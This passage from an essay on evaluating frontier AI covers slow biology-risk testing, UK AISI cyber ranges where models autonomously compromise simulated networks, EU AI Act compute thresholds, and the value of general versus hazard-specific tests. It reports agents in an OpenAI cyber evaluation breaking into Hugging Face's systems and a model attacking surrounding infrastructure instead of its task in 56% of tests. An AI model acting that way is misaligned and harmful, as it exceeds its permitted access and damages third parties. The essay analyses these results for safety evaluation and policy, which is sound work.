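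Testing for CB-2 is also slow. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's public evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold, and noted that this evidence depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026.

### Cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its scope as "domains critical to national security and public safety", so it too starts from hazards. For cyberattacks it uses *ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute had previously adapted public hacking puzzles, but these were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring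 poorly.

| Range | What the model attacks | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, in 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

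The results for the first two ranges come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and are for a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

AISI's Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had done so with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168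 and a median length of 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

With twelve successes in twelve runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least 78%. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are a sample of only one network. That network was also unusual in that it was small, used no cloud services, and had automated protection but no person or AI responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

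Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result better supports the narrower claim that a model can sometimes compromise a fairly well-defended network without human help once it has a way to reach the internal systems. One clear success is enough to establish that claim. Failures are always weaker evidence against it, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools or more time.

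Such failures often occur because testers allow too little computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on the two earlier ranges, in which performance rose with the logarithm of the computation used per attempt and showed no sign of levelling off. In its separate collection of short hacking tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million, that run would have stopped after about 3% of its tokens and counted as a failure. AISI's cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but testing what a patient attacker could do requires a much higher one.

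### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not list the tasks or give them weights. As with the definitions of general intelligence, whether a model qualifies can depend on how the tasks are divided.

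The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore use a proxy. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. A model that meets both criteria but can only transcribe speech still isn't general-purpose.

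The second threshold is 10^25 operations, which a model with 100 billion parameters would reach if trained on the same 17 trillion tokens. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include test results, autonomy and number of users. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

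The law uses a rough measure of generality to select models for close examination, but the examination itself focuses on particular hazards. Developers of models with systemic risk must test for those risks and reduce them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a systemic risk category for cyber offence, which includes making large, sophisticated attacks much easier to carry out.

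Training computation is a practical proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and because it is easier to agree on than the meaning of "distinct". But it only measures what went into a model. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and it excludes the computation people use when they run the model, which made a large difference on AISI's ranges.

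### General scores and hazard tests

The best argument for general measures is that they can give early warning. A good hazard test takes months to build, and even its builders may misjudge how long it will last, as AISI did with Zero Energy. Scores such as the Epoch index and METR's time horizons draw on tests that already exist. If one jumps, testers have a reason to repeat their hazard tests sooner, though the strength of that reason depends on how far general ability carries over to the hazard.

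General measures can also draw attention to models whose dangers nobody has listed. OpenAI's criteria cover a harm only if someone has thought of a way it could happen. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI designed a test for that behaviour. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI could not have known from a general score to write this test before the incident. At most, the score could have been a reason to watch more capable agents more closely in unfamiliar situations.

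Developers already use general comparisons to save work. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This comparison needs no task weights, but it only holds if the earlier judgement about Mythos 5 was right and the evaluations include the tasks Sonnet 5 does best.

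Hazard-specific tests are necessary when models have different strengths, as A and B do. Epoch AI describes a real case in which GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked similar on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, because both scored close to the maximum. Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, which includes newer and harder tests, showed a large gap. The index helped only because it included those harder tests, so measuring the right hazard isn't enough if the tests are too easy.

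Hazard tests also help developers choose safeguards. A developer can't tell from a high general score whether to restrict advice on growing viruses or to isolate its training network from the internet. Hazard tests should therefore carry more weight than a general score in decisions about release, and a good general score should never cancel out a bad result on a hazard test.

Using general measures to decide which models to examine, and hazard tests to decide what to do about them, seems reasonable but can miss narrow systems. A small model trained only on viral genomes might be useful to someone designing a weapon, yet show no "significant generality" and need far fewer than 10^23 operations to train. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap because it mainly covers frontier models and agents that substantially extend what AI can do. To catch such a narrow model, regulators would have to look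 at what it was built for, because its general score would give them no reason to test it.
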